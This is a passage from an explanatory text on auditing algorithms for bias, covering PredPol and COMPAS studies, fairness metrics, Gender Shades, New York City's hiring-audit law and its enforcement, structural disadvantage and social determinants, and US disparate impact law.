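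In Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared days when PredPol's algorithm chose patrol locations with days when human analysts did, assigning the days at random. They found no significant difference in the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group. Two of the researchers had helped found PredPol, but the random assignment makes this one of the stronger studies. Its main limitation is that the analysts may have had the same biases as the software. It also did not test what happens after years of patrols and retraining.

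Jabri used a change in PredPol's settings to study the effects of police patrols. In November 2019, a large American city added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes the software predicted. PredPol kept making predictions under the old settings but didn't send them to officers. Jabri could compare squares that police had been told to patrol with similar squares that the old settings would have chosen.

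Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 listed squares. They also widened racial disparities in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell without a matching fall for Black people, and there was weaker evidence that more Black people were arrested over traffic incidents.

These findings complicate Ensign's model, which assumes patrols discover crime but do not prevent it. If patrols deter burglary, the number of recorded crimes falls and the software tends to send officers elsewhere. If patrols uncover traffic offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, the number of recorded crimes rises. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software uses. The city did not include traffic offences in its forecasts, so the extra traffic arrests could not attract more patrols through PredPol, but they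 could still appear in the criminal records that employers and courts use.

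## What ordinary bias audits measure and what they leave out

Jabri needed two sets of forecasts for the same city, including one the police never received, to find out how patrols changed arrests. Most bias audits are much simpler. The auditor compares a system's decisions about different groups, or gives it invented cases that differ in one detail, and reports any gap. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count an assessment as an audit only if it is independent of the team that built the system and is meant to hold someone accountable. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with the work of journalists, law firms, regulators and others, and concluded that only some audits achieve the intended accountability.

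### Four common tests

The simplest test compares selection rates:

selection rate of a group = members selected ÷ members who applied

impact ratio of a group = its selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many US workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

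Selection rates don't show whether decisions were right, so other audits compare errors. An auditor who knows which applicants could do the job can calculate the share of suitable applicants the tool rejected (the false negative rate), the share of unsuitable applicants it selected (the false positive rate) and the share of selected applicants who are suitable (precision). If a smaller share of one group is suitable, no tool that selects both suitable and unsuitable applicants can equalise all three measures across groups, because equal error rates would produce fewer correct selections per mistaken one in that group.

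This explains a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both were largely right about the numbers but used different definitions of fairness.

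A third kind of audit compares similar people. If *x* stands for the characteristics that the auditor holds fixed, such as experience, then:

gap = P(selected | x, group A) − P(selected | x, group B)

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues generalized this idea in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). Under their definition, somebody has to choose a scale of how similar people are for the task, and two people's chances of an outcome can then differ by no more than the distance between them on that scale.

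Finally, an auditor can change only the name or group label on a file, run it through the system again, and average the difference over many files:

effect = average of [ score(x, name A) − score(x, name B) ]

Swap tests come from social science. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces them to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers documented discrimination that was still legal. In the 1970s, the US housing department paid for large studies in which real people went looking for homes. Researchers later switched mostly to fictitious applications, which are cheaper and easier to control. In the best-known study, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications in response to over 1,300 job advertisements, and those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks.

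### One tool, conflicting results

Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply for a job, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women are experienced. A tool that considers only experience selects 50% of the experienced applicants and 20% of the others. It therefore selects 40% of the men (100 + 20 = 120) and 30% of the women (50 + 40 = 90). The impact ratio is 0.75, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. But the gap disappears when the auditor compares men and women with the same experience, and a swap test shows no difference because the tool ignores names.

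To compare errors as well, suppose that 60% of the experienced applicants and 30% of the others would do the job well, and that the tool cannot identify which ones.

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 40% | 30% |
| Experienced applicants selected | 50% | 50% |
| Inexperienced applicants selected | 20% | 20% |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 56% | 65% |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 36% | 27% |
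| Selected applicants who are suitable | 55% | 47% |

The tool is more likely to reject suitable women than suitable men, because the women more often lack experience. Yet the women it accepts are less likely to be suitable than the men it accepts. A critic of the tool could cite the 65%, and someone who thinks it too generous to women could cite the 47%.

The tool's audit result depends mainly on whether the auditor controls for experience. Like controlling for credit scores in the mortgage studies, this suits a test for direct discrimination but hides disadvantage caused by earlier decisions. A tool that relies on a single variable will always pass a test that holds that variable fixed, regardless of why people differ on it.

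The same choice arose over graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Peter Bickel and colleagues (1975) found that most of the gap disappeared when they compared men and women within departments, and that these comparisons together showed a small bias in favour of women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. The researchers cleared the admissions committees, but suggested that earlier schooling and socialisation had steered women towards crowded fields.

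Leaving out a control can also hide discrimination. In a reversed version of the example, 200 of the women and 100 of the men are experienced. The tool selects 38% of experienced women and 14% of other women, and treats men as before. It now selects 90 people of each sex, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1, even though every woman has a worse chance than a man with the same experience.

### Combined groups and small numbers

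Auditors also have to decide which groups to compare. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women, so the researchers assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

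IBM's software misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people. These averages don't show the gap between darker-skinned women, with an error rate of 34.7%, and lighter-skinned men, with 0.3%. Face++ had similar error rates for darker-skinned men (0.7%) and lighter-skinned men (0.8%), but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Someone who had checked Face++ for differences by skin colour only among men would have found no problem, much like the courts in Crenshaw's cases.

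*Gender Shades* is also one of the audits that led to changes. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported in *Actionable Auditing* that all three companies it had tested released new versions within seven months. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's fell from 34.7% to 17%. Amazon, which the original study had not tested, had a rate of 31%. This suggests that public criticism of named companies mattered, although the improvement may have had other causes.

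An employer's auditor can test only the people who applied, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru could collect more photographs. Suppose only ten Native American women apply to an employer that selects 30% of everyone else. If the tool treats them equally, it still has a 38% chance of selecting two or fewer and failing the four-fifths rule. If it halves their chances, it still has an 18% chance of selecting at least three and passing. Auditors can combine data from several years or several employers, but this may hide a problem that exists at only one employer.

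### Whether an auditor can change only race

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the Yale legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenged the idea that a swap test isolates the effect of race because nothing else in the file changes. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, makes himself up as a white man and finds that a newsagent won't charge him.

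Kohler-Hausmann criticises the view that researchers can vary race on its own, as they can give a drug to one of two otherwise identical people in a medical trial. She argues that being Black in the United States partly consists in having a position within a set of social relations and meanings, which affect where people live and how others interpret their names and speech. If researchers include these in the comparison, they change much more than one thing. Without them, only a skin tone or a string of letters differs, and it is no longer clear why a reaction to that would be racial discrimination.

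The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to software in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). Computer scientists often define fairness with causal diagrams, in which an arrow might run from an applicant's sex to her choice of department. The arrow implies that sex is separate from the choice and causes it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of the features treated as effects help make up the social category of sex, so no one can change a person's sex in the diagram while holding them all fixed. In the Berkeley case, whether to control for department would then depend on a view about what sex is and what fairness requires, which the diagram cannot supply.

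The way institutions record race makes the problem worse. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Alex Hanna and colleagues criticised treating race as a fixed attribute of an individual. They distinguished several dimensions of race that can differ for the same person, including how people identify themselves, which box they tick on a form, how others see them, and how they believe others see them. The federal employment form that supplies New York's audit categories, for example, has counted Hispanic people only as Hispanic, whatever their race. An audit based on it would not count a Black Hispanic woman as Black, even if recruiters treated her worse because they saw her as Black.

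Defenders of swap tests can accept much of this. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying the decision-maker's perception of race, which a researcher can vary at random, instead of race itself. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) compared race to a "bundle of sticks", such as names, dialect, neighbourhood and skin colour, some of which researchers can change while leaving the others alone. This is easier with software, because an auditor can run the same file twice and change only one feature.

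The objection therefore does little to weaken a positive result. If a tool gives a file a lower score under a Black name, it is responding to the name, and the employer has something to explain whatever the right theory of race may be. A negative result shows only that those names made no difference to those files. In Törnberg's experiments, models that favoured Black names marked down African American English. Suppose a tool ignores names but penalises membership of a Black students' society. An auditor would have to decide whether to keep the society on both versions of the CV, and Kohler-Hausmann thinks an auditor cannot make that kind of decision without a view about what race is.

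Swap tests also usually cover only one stage of a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues describe a review by Lincoln Quillian and others of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 followed applicants through to a job offer, and these showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. The sociologist Lauren Rivera identified nine stages of hiring at elite firms. Interviewers there favoured people who shared their culture and manner, which gave applicants from privileged backgrounds an advantage. The iterated audit by Bohren and colleagues covers two rounds of applications, but no study of job advertisements can cover vacancies filled through friends.

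People may also use a tool differently from the way its maker recommends. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety. The ACLU had used the default setting of 80%.

### New York City's audit law

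In July 2023, New York City began enforcing *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the first law to require employers to publish bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to automated tools that employers and employment agencies use in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and that they can request an alternative process. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

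Under the city's rules, the law covers only tools that an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% would normally fall outside the law.

The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so the law incorporates part of Crenshaw's argument. But it doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in practice often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

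For tools that score people, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 applicants are 15 men and 5 women. The audit would show a ratio of 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

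### What the published audits contain

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and only 18 had posted an audit. Employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers their tools that a missing audit does not prove a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Employers with poor results also have a reason to decide that the law does not apply to them, so the published results are probably better than typical.

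Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. Thirty-one organisations had posted them, including some of the software's vendors. The team found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex, never for sex alone. Wright's team had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be.

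Readers can learn little about an employer from many of the figures it publishes. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, and Gerchick's team found what appeared to be identical results in reports posted by companies as different as JetBlue and Pfizer. Auditors can also use test data if there isn't enough historical data. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so its results could not measure how the tool treats real people.

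Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several this was true of most applicants. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. But if another 100 applicants did not state their sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 20%, if the employer selected none of them, to 70%, if it selected them all. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4.

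Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure is a worst case, calculated by assigning everyone with missing data to a single group. When the researchers assumed instead that these people had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

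### Weak enforcement and a tougher agency

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

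The department's leadership changed a few weeks later. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes cases from his first months about matters such as hidden hotel fees and delivery workers' pay, but none about hiring algorithms. By autumn, AI had become a clearer priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires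 a study of how such tools affect employees.

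## How an audit can measure structural disadvantage

Under New York's law, auditors compare selection rates at a single tool. Sociologists such as Reskin trace disparities through several institutions, and an auditor who follows them has to find out where a tool's inputs came from and what happened to people afterwards. The work has five steps:

1. Choose which decisions the audit covers.
2. Find out which inputs earlier discrimination has shaped, and how much those inputs affect the result.
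3. Decide which differences between people to hold fixed.
4. Follow the same people through several decisions.
5. Record what happens after the decision, both to the people and to the data.

### Choosing the boundary

The hiring tool in the earlier example selected 40% of 300 men and 30% of 300 women. It ignored sex, but it selected 50% of applicants with experience and 20% of those without, and 200 of the men had experience compared with 100 of the women. Suppose an auditor also studies the employers who offered these people their first jobs, and concludes that discrimination there explains half of the experience gap. Without that discrimination, 150 women would have had experience. The tool would then have selected 75 of them and 30 of the other women, or 35% of all the women. So systemic discrimination within the chosen boundary accounts for 5 points of the 10-point gap in selection rates,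 and the other 5 remain unexplained.

The measured disadvantage depends on which causes the audit counts. If biased careers advice at school accounts for another 30 of the 100 women "missing" from the experienced group, an audit that counts this advice will report a higher figure than one that leaves it out.

| Decisions the audit covers | Systemic part of the 10-point gap |
|---|---|
| The tool alone | 0 points |
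| The tool and first jobs | 5 points |
| The tool, first jobs and careers advice | 8 points |
| All earlier decisions, assuming men and women started out equal | 10 points |

The last row includes 2 points that may have an innocent cause, such as a difference in age. The parts add up exactly only because experience raises everyone's chance of selection by the same 30 points.

Bohren and colleagues suggest choosing a boundary based on the available data, the decisions policymakers could change, or the forces a researcher wants to study. An employer comparing two tools may need only the second row, while a city deciding whether to fund schools or job placements needs the third. It would be sensible to fix the boundary before seeing any results, since a vendor has a reason to prefer a narrow one and a campaigner a wide one.

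An audit's boundary can also include later decisions, because people anticipate them. A defence lawyer who expects a discriminatory jury may accept a plea deal. In an audit of plea deals alone, the deal would look like the defendant's free choice.

### Tracing inputs and choosing controls

For each input, the auditor asks who produced it and whether equally able people from different groups were equally likely to get it. In hiring, for example, applicants get their experience from past employers and their references from managers. The auditor then measures how much the input changes the result, because a biased input does not always do harm. Suppose nurses rate patients' risk as low, medium or high, and doctors screen everyone rated medium or high. Black patients whom the nurses wrongly rate medium instead of high still get screened, but those wrongly rated low do not.

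Bohren and colleagues describe two ways to combine these measurements. With a simple input, such as one previous job, a researcher can separately estimate how discrimination affects it and how much it helps an applicant, as Bohren's team did at the car companies. Recommendation letters vary in too many ways to use this method, so the team had managers rate applications with whole letters. The second method suits software because an auditor can run a tool thousands of times on different documents.

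An audit also needs to examine missing evidence. In a doctoral thesis on networks and rankings, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) examines rankings built from comparisons between pairs of people. If evaluators seldom include members of a minority in the comparisons, some ranking methods treat the lack of comparisons as a lack of merit. Evaluators may also favour their own group. Ferrara and co-workers developed a method that estimates each evaluator's bias and corrects the ranking for it. The method assumes that a true order of merit exists, which Ferrara acknowledges is often doubtful.

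Controlling for experience is appropriate when testing for direct discrimination, but it hides the effects of earlier decisions, as the controls in the mortgage studies do. If the boundary includes first jobs, the auditor can report the gap with and without the control. Here the gap is 10 points without the control and zero with it, so differences in experience account for all of women's disadvantage.

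An employer may still have a good reason to let the tool use experience, since experienced applicants in the example are twice as likely as the others to do the job well. But that does not make experience a suitable control when the auditor is measuring how much disadvantage the tool passes on.

Equal selection rates can also hide unequal treatment. A model might favour women on one input and penalise them on another, so that the two effects cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara's thesis proposes calculating how much each input contributed to each person's score, then testing whether a second model can predict people's group from those contributions alone. If it can, the inputs contribute differently to the scores of different groups.

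### Following people through a hiring process

Suppose the employer interviews everyone the tool selects, 120 men and 90 women, and hires 30 of the men and 18 of the women. The hiring rates are 10% for men and 6% for women, so the impact ratio falls from 0.75 after the tool's selection to 0.6 after the interviews. If interviewers had hired a quarter of the women they saw, the same share as for men, the women's hiring rate would have been 7.5%. The tool's selection therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the final 4-point gap, and the interviews account for 1.5. Even the 1.5 points need not be direct discrimination, because 55% of the men the tool selected would do the job well, compared with 47% of the women, and good interviewers might notice that difference.

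*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of this kind at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which finds candidates for employers. The auditing firm Eticas examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an analyst turns it into filters and keywords and enters them in TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst shortlists candidates from the profiles TalentClue returns, and the employer interviews them and makes the final choice.

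Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's impact ratio at the shortlisting stage was 0.786, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, based on only 285 people. The gap between men and women in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would not have accurately described the other.

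The most striking result was that nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this age group made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Eticas found this by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. An auditor who compared only selection rates would have missed it, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. A filter or a fault in the records seems a more likely cause of a total absence than many separate decisions by analysts.

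The audit could locate disparities but explain few of them. The agency did not record the analysts' keywords or the profiles that TalentClue left out, and it did not systematically track what happened after the shortlist. The data did not include skills or work experience, so Eticas could not compare equally qualified men and women. Gender was also missing from 24% of the records. The vendor withheld its matching method from the agency and the auditors.

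### Social determinants

Some barriers are conditions of a place, such as a poorly funded school, and affect everyone there whatever their race or sex. Tang, London and colleagues argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that auditors should measure these conditions directly. They say that researchers on fairness in machine learning often drop addresses from their data instead.

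Tang and colleagues define a social determinant as a variable that describes a context, such as a neighbourhood or an institution, so everyone in that context has the same value. Social forces, such as public investment, must account for much of its variation between contexts. If researchers calculate it from data on individuals, they must also group those individuals by a boundary that does not depend on their own characteristics. Tang and colleagues apply these conditions to five variables that housing segregation has linked in the United States.

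| Variable | Describes a context | Socially shaped condition | Independent boundary | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | No | – | – | Protected attribute |
| Postcode | Yes | No | Yes | Not a social determinant |
| Racial make-up of a redlined district | Yes | Yes | No | Proxy for race |
| Racial make-up of a postcode area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |
| School funding per pupil in a postcode area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |

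A postcode is only a label that nobody can improve, but a government can increase school funding in the area it covers. The redlined districts fail the test because their mapmakers drew the boundaries around residents of particular races, whereas American postcodes follow postal routes. Other boundaries are harder to classify. Segregation influenced some American school districts, so funding per pupil by district might fail the test while still measuring a real barrier.

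### Correcting for race alone

Tang and colleagues use a mathematical model of college admissions to show how a correction based only on race can burden people in poor regions. In the model, applicants come from a rich region or a poor one, and minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor one. Applicants' preparation depends on their region, not their race. The college reserves a share of its places for minority applicants that is larger than their share of all applicants.

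Suppose 200 minority and 800 majority applicants compete for 240 places. The college reserves 80 places for the minority, whose proportional share would be 48. It therefore admits 40% of minority applicants and 20% of majority applicants, and in the model these rates apply in both regions. If the top 40% in the rich region score 60 or more, a minority applicant there needs 60. If schools in the poor region are only slightly worse, its top 20% might score 72 or more, so a majority applicant there needs 12 points more than a minority applicant from the rich region's better schools.

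If schools in the poor region are much worse, its top 20% might start at 48, and the burden disappears. In general, let F(q) be the share of a region's applicants who do at least as well as score level *q*. The quota imposes the burden unless:

max F_rich(q) / F_poor(q) ≥ minority admission rate / majority admission rate

In the example, the right side is 2, so avoiding the burden requires some score that applicants from the rich region are at least twice as likely to reach, though such a score does not guarantee avoiding it. Tang and colleagues conclude, paradoxically, that a racial quota becomes more likely to create this new injustice as the regions become more equal.

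The paradox depends on a step in the proof where the college admits the same share of a racial group from each region. If the college instead set a single cut-off for each racial group, majority applicants from the poor region would always face a higher cut-off than minority applicants from the rich one, however unequal the schools were. The burden is therefore a more robust result than the paradox. The model also leaves out racial discrimination within schools, which could justify a lower cut-off for minority applicants in the rich region.

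Tang and colleagues analyse strict racial quotas in college admissions, which have been unconstitutional in the United States since 1978, and two other policies. Giving extra credit to minority applicants can, under some further assumptions, help minority applicants in the rich region more than those in the poor one. Admitting the top few per cent from every region moves places from the rich region to the poor one, regardless of the applicants' race.

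### Census and breast-screening data

People who share a race and a sex can live in very different conditions. Tang and colleagues combined 2023 census data from California with the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks neighbourhoods by socioeconomic disadvantage. The median income of African American women was $38,000 a year in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. People with more money can move to less deprived areas, and the index itself takes income into account, so these figures don't measure how much an area lowers its residents' incomes.

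They also trained models to predict income from census data, then adjusted them so that different races received favourable predictions at similar rates. For one type of model, the overall racial gap fell from 14 percentage points to 2.5. The gaps within each kind of area were larger.

| Area deprivation | African American | White | Asian | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.5% | 69.8% | 68.1% | 4.4 points |
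| Medium | 62.5% | 60.0% | 53.6% | 8.9 points |
| High | 50.4% | 51.7% | 41.9% | 9.8 points |

If a group lives mostly in areas where everyone gets fewer favourable predictions, a model must favour that group within areas to give it the same overall rate as other groups. An auditor can therefore require equal rates overall or within each kind of area, but usually not both. Adding the deprivation index as an input to the models did not reliably reduce the racial gap.

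The medical study used about 54,000 screening mammograms from some 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, an American health system, between 2012 and 2022. White women in the most deprived quarter of the index had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than those in the least deprived quarter, and the difference in medians was nearly five years. The health system used the same screening guideline everywhere, so a difference in official advice could not explain the delay. Poor transport or poor access to care might explain it, but the researchers did not test these causes. Some women may also have had earlier scans elsewhere.

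Tang and colleagues then simulated 100,000 women in a rich region and 100,000 in a poor one, using national rates of breast cancer by age. They assumed that women continued regular screening after their first, so they counted an early detection whenever the first screening came at or before the age at which the cancer began. With 10,000 screenings at the poor region's usual ages, that region averaged 1,367 early detections. With the rich region's usual ages, it averaged 1,461, about 7% more. They caution against reading this as a causal estimate of the harm done by structural barriers.

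Critics could say that deprivation is just another attribute to equalise, or that existing causal models already include it as an effect of race. Tang and colleagues reply that the purpose is to find conditions that somebody can change. In a causal diagram, an arrow from race to education may represent school funding and much else, but imagining a person of a different race does not show what better funding would achieve. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made a related criticism of such diagrams.

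Tang and colleagues also propose a protocol for auditing variables. Auditors should explain how social forces produce each variable, report results separately for each of its levels, and check whether the conclusions hold when the boundaries change. They should also measure how strongly each variable correlates with protected attributes, because a company could use neighbourhood data to discriminate by race while claiming neutrality. Tang and colleagues call this "proxy laundering". If the correlation is too high, auditors should use a coarser measure, drop the variable or justify keeping it. But in a segregated city, the conditions that matter most may correlate most strongly with race, so dropping them could remove the evidence the auditor needs. A better safeguard, which the researchers also propose, is to use such variables to audit contexts and keep them out of decisions about individuals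 unless there is a clear, documented reason.

### After the decision

An auditor who examines only the decision will also miss its effect on later data. Ferrara and colleagues simulated social networks with a majority and a minority, in which an algorithm repeatedly recommended new connections. After each round, they added the recommended links and removed others at random to keep the total number of links constant. They then counted how many of the most prominent 10% of members belonged to the minority.

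Four of the five algorithms reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's, and the same four tended to recommend people who were already popular. In some simulations, minority members gained links with one another but still lost visibility, so counting their connections would have been misleading. The results come from artificial networks because companies rarely release their algorithms or data. Nobody has yet shown that a particular platform behaves this way.

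An auditor of the hiring tool could check every year whether rejected applicants had found work elsewhere and whether the experience gap among new applicants had widened. Tang and colleagues recommend similar monitoring of places. If a lender's model cuts credit to deprived areas and those areas then decline, the next model will learn from data the first one helped produce.

### Who commissions an audit and who takes part

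Whoever pays for an audit can limit what it examines. In Barcelona, the terms of the funding restricted Eticas to bias and fairness, so it identified possible problems with privacy and governance but did not assess them quantitatively. Employers and vendors can also decide how much to reveal. Vecchione and colleagues point out that a consultancy's report on the hiring software company HireVue found no bias in the company's assessments but gave no details of the data used.

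Early studies of discrimination gave affected people a larger role. In the community self-surveys of the 1940s and 1950s, residents organised the research and conducted the interviews, with training from academics. A 1951 manual argued that people trust knowledge they have gathered themselves and are more willing to act on it. The groups relied on persuasion, and some met the organisations they had studied to discuss the results.

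These partnerships later became less common because they took a lot of time, universities gave little credit for them, and fictitious applications removed the need for testers from the community. Many of the newer studies sent only one application to each employer, which measures discrimination across a labour market efficiently but cannot identify which employers discriminate. Cherry and Bendick, whose history of the method Vecchione and colleagues draw on, called the result "villainy without villains". Auditors of a named system can avoid this problem and combine statistics with the accounts of people the system has affected.

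The study of British Uber drivers, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, revived some of the older practice. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that campaigns and litigates for platform workers, and drivers helped choose the questions. The drivers wanted to know about pay and the company's share of fares, so the researchers designed new analyses instead of applying standard fairness measures. Comparing drivers by race or sex would not have revealed a fall in everyone's pay.

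People without technical training can also help with audits. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), members of queer communities used guided questions and a list of types of harm to identify concrete harms from their own experience. But the scenarios they considered were hypothetical, and the method has not yet been tested on a working system. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes workshops with educators in Hawai‘i, which showed that local context affects which outputs people find worrying and what tools they need to examine them.

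Volunteers may be unrepresentative, and individual complaints can be misleading. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they shared their assets. Many others reported similar experiences, but New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple of wrongdoing. Vecchione and colleagues suggest that communities identify possible problems and researchers then test them systematically, which seems reasonable.

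### Scarce data, disputed causes and blame

Few organisations know what happened to the people they rejected, and some lack even basic information about those people. Ferrara notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts access to the sensitive data that auditors need to compare groups. The same law lets people request their own records, as the Uber drivers did. Tang and colleagues propose keeping exact addresses in restricted storage and giving developers only area measures, such as a deprivation score. If an area is very small, someone might still identify the few people who live there.

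Auditors can still estimate a range from incomplete data. If the evidence on first jobs shows only that discrimination caused between a quarter and three-quarters of the experience gap, then between 2.5 and 7.5 of the 10 points are systemic. An agency could make the next audit much better by saving its search terms and the profiles it passes over. For small groups, Ferrara recommends statistical tests suited to the sample size, so that auditors can state the smallest disparity the data could reveal.

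The causes are also open to dispute. Fewer women may have applied for first jobs in the trade, and the auditor then has to decide whether they preferred other work or expected rejection. But an ordinary audit also rests on a causal judgement. An auditor who controls for experience and reports no gap has treated the experience gap as irrelevant to the question, often without saying so. Publishing the results under several boundaries and sets of controls lets readers see how much the findings depend on each choice.

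A vendor might fairly complain that a wide boundary makes it responsible for discrimination by other employers. The hiring tool adds no direct discrimination, and the vendor had no influence over first jobs. An audit report should therefore list the parts of the gap separately: 0 points from unequal treatment by the tool, 5 points from first jobs, and 5 points unexplained.

However, the vendor controls how much experience counts. If the tool raised experienced applicants' chances by 15 points instead of 30, the gap between men and women would fall from 10 points to 5, and the part due to first jobs would fall from 5 points to 2.5. The employer would probably get more unsuitable candidates, and it may decide that the smaller gap does not justify this. Barcelona Activa could not consider this trade-off because it did not know how TalentClue weighted the information about its candidates.

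## What the law counts as discrimination by an automated system

An audit can attribute parts of a gap to the tool, earlier employers and unknown causes, but a court has to decide whether anyone is liable. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. An employer commits it by telling a tool to reject women, or by screening by postcode to keep Black applicants out. The concept fits less well when a model has learned to mark down a dialect without anyone noticing, because there may be no motive.

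Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if its effects are unequal and unjustified, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a power station in North Carolina, where it had confined Black workers to the lowest-paid department. It required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass general aptitude tests to get better jobs. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the requirements took effect did the work well without meeting them.

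The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and both acted as "built-in headwinds" for Black workers. The Court also noted that segregated schools had given those workers an inferior education. The company was therefore liable for passing on a disadvantage that the schools had created. Bohren and colleagues would call this systemic discrimination.

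### The three steps of a claim

In 1989 the Supreme Court made impact claims harder to win by leaving workers to disprove an employer's justification. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which sets out three steps:

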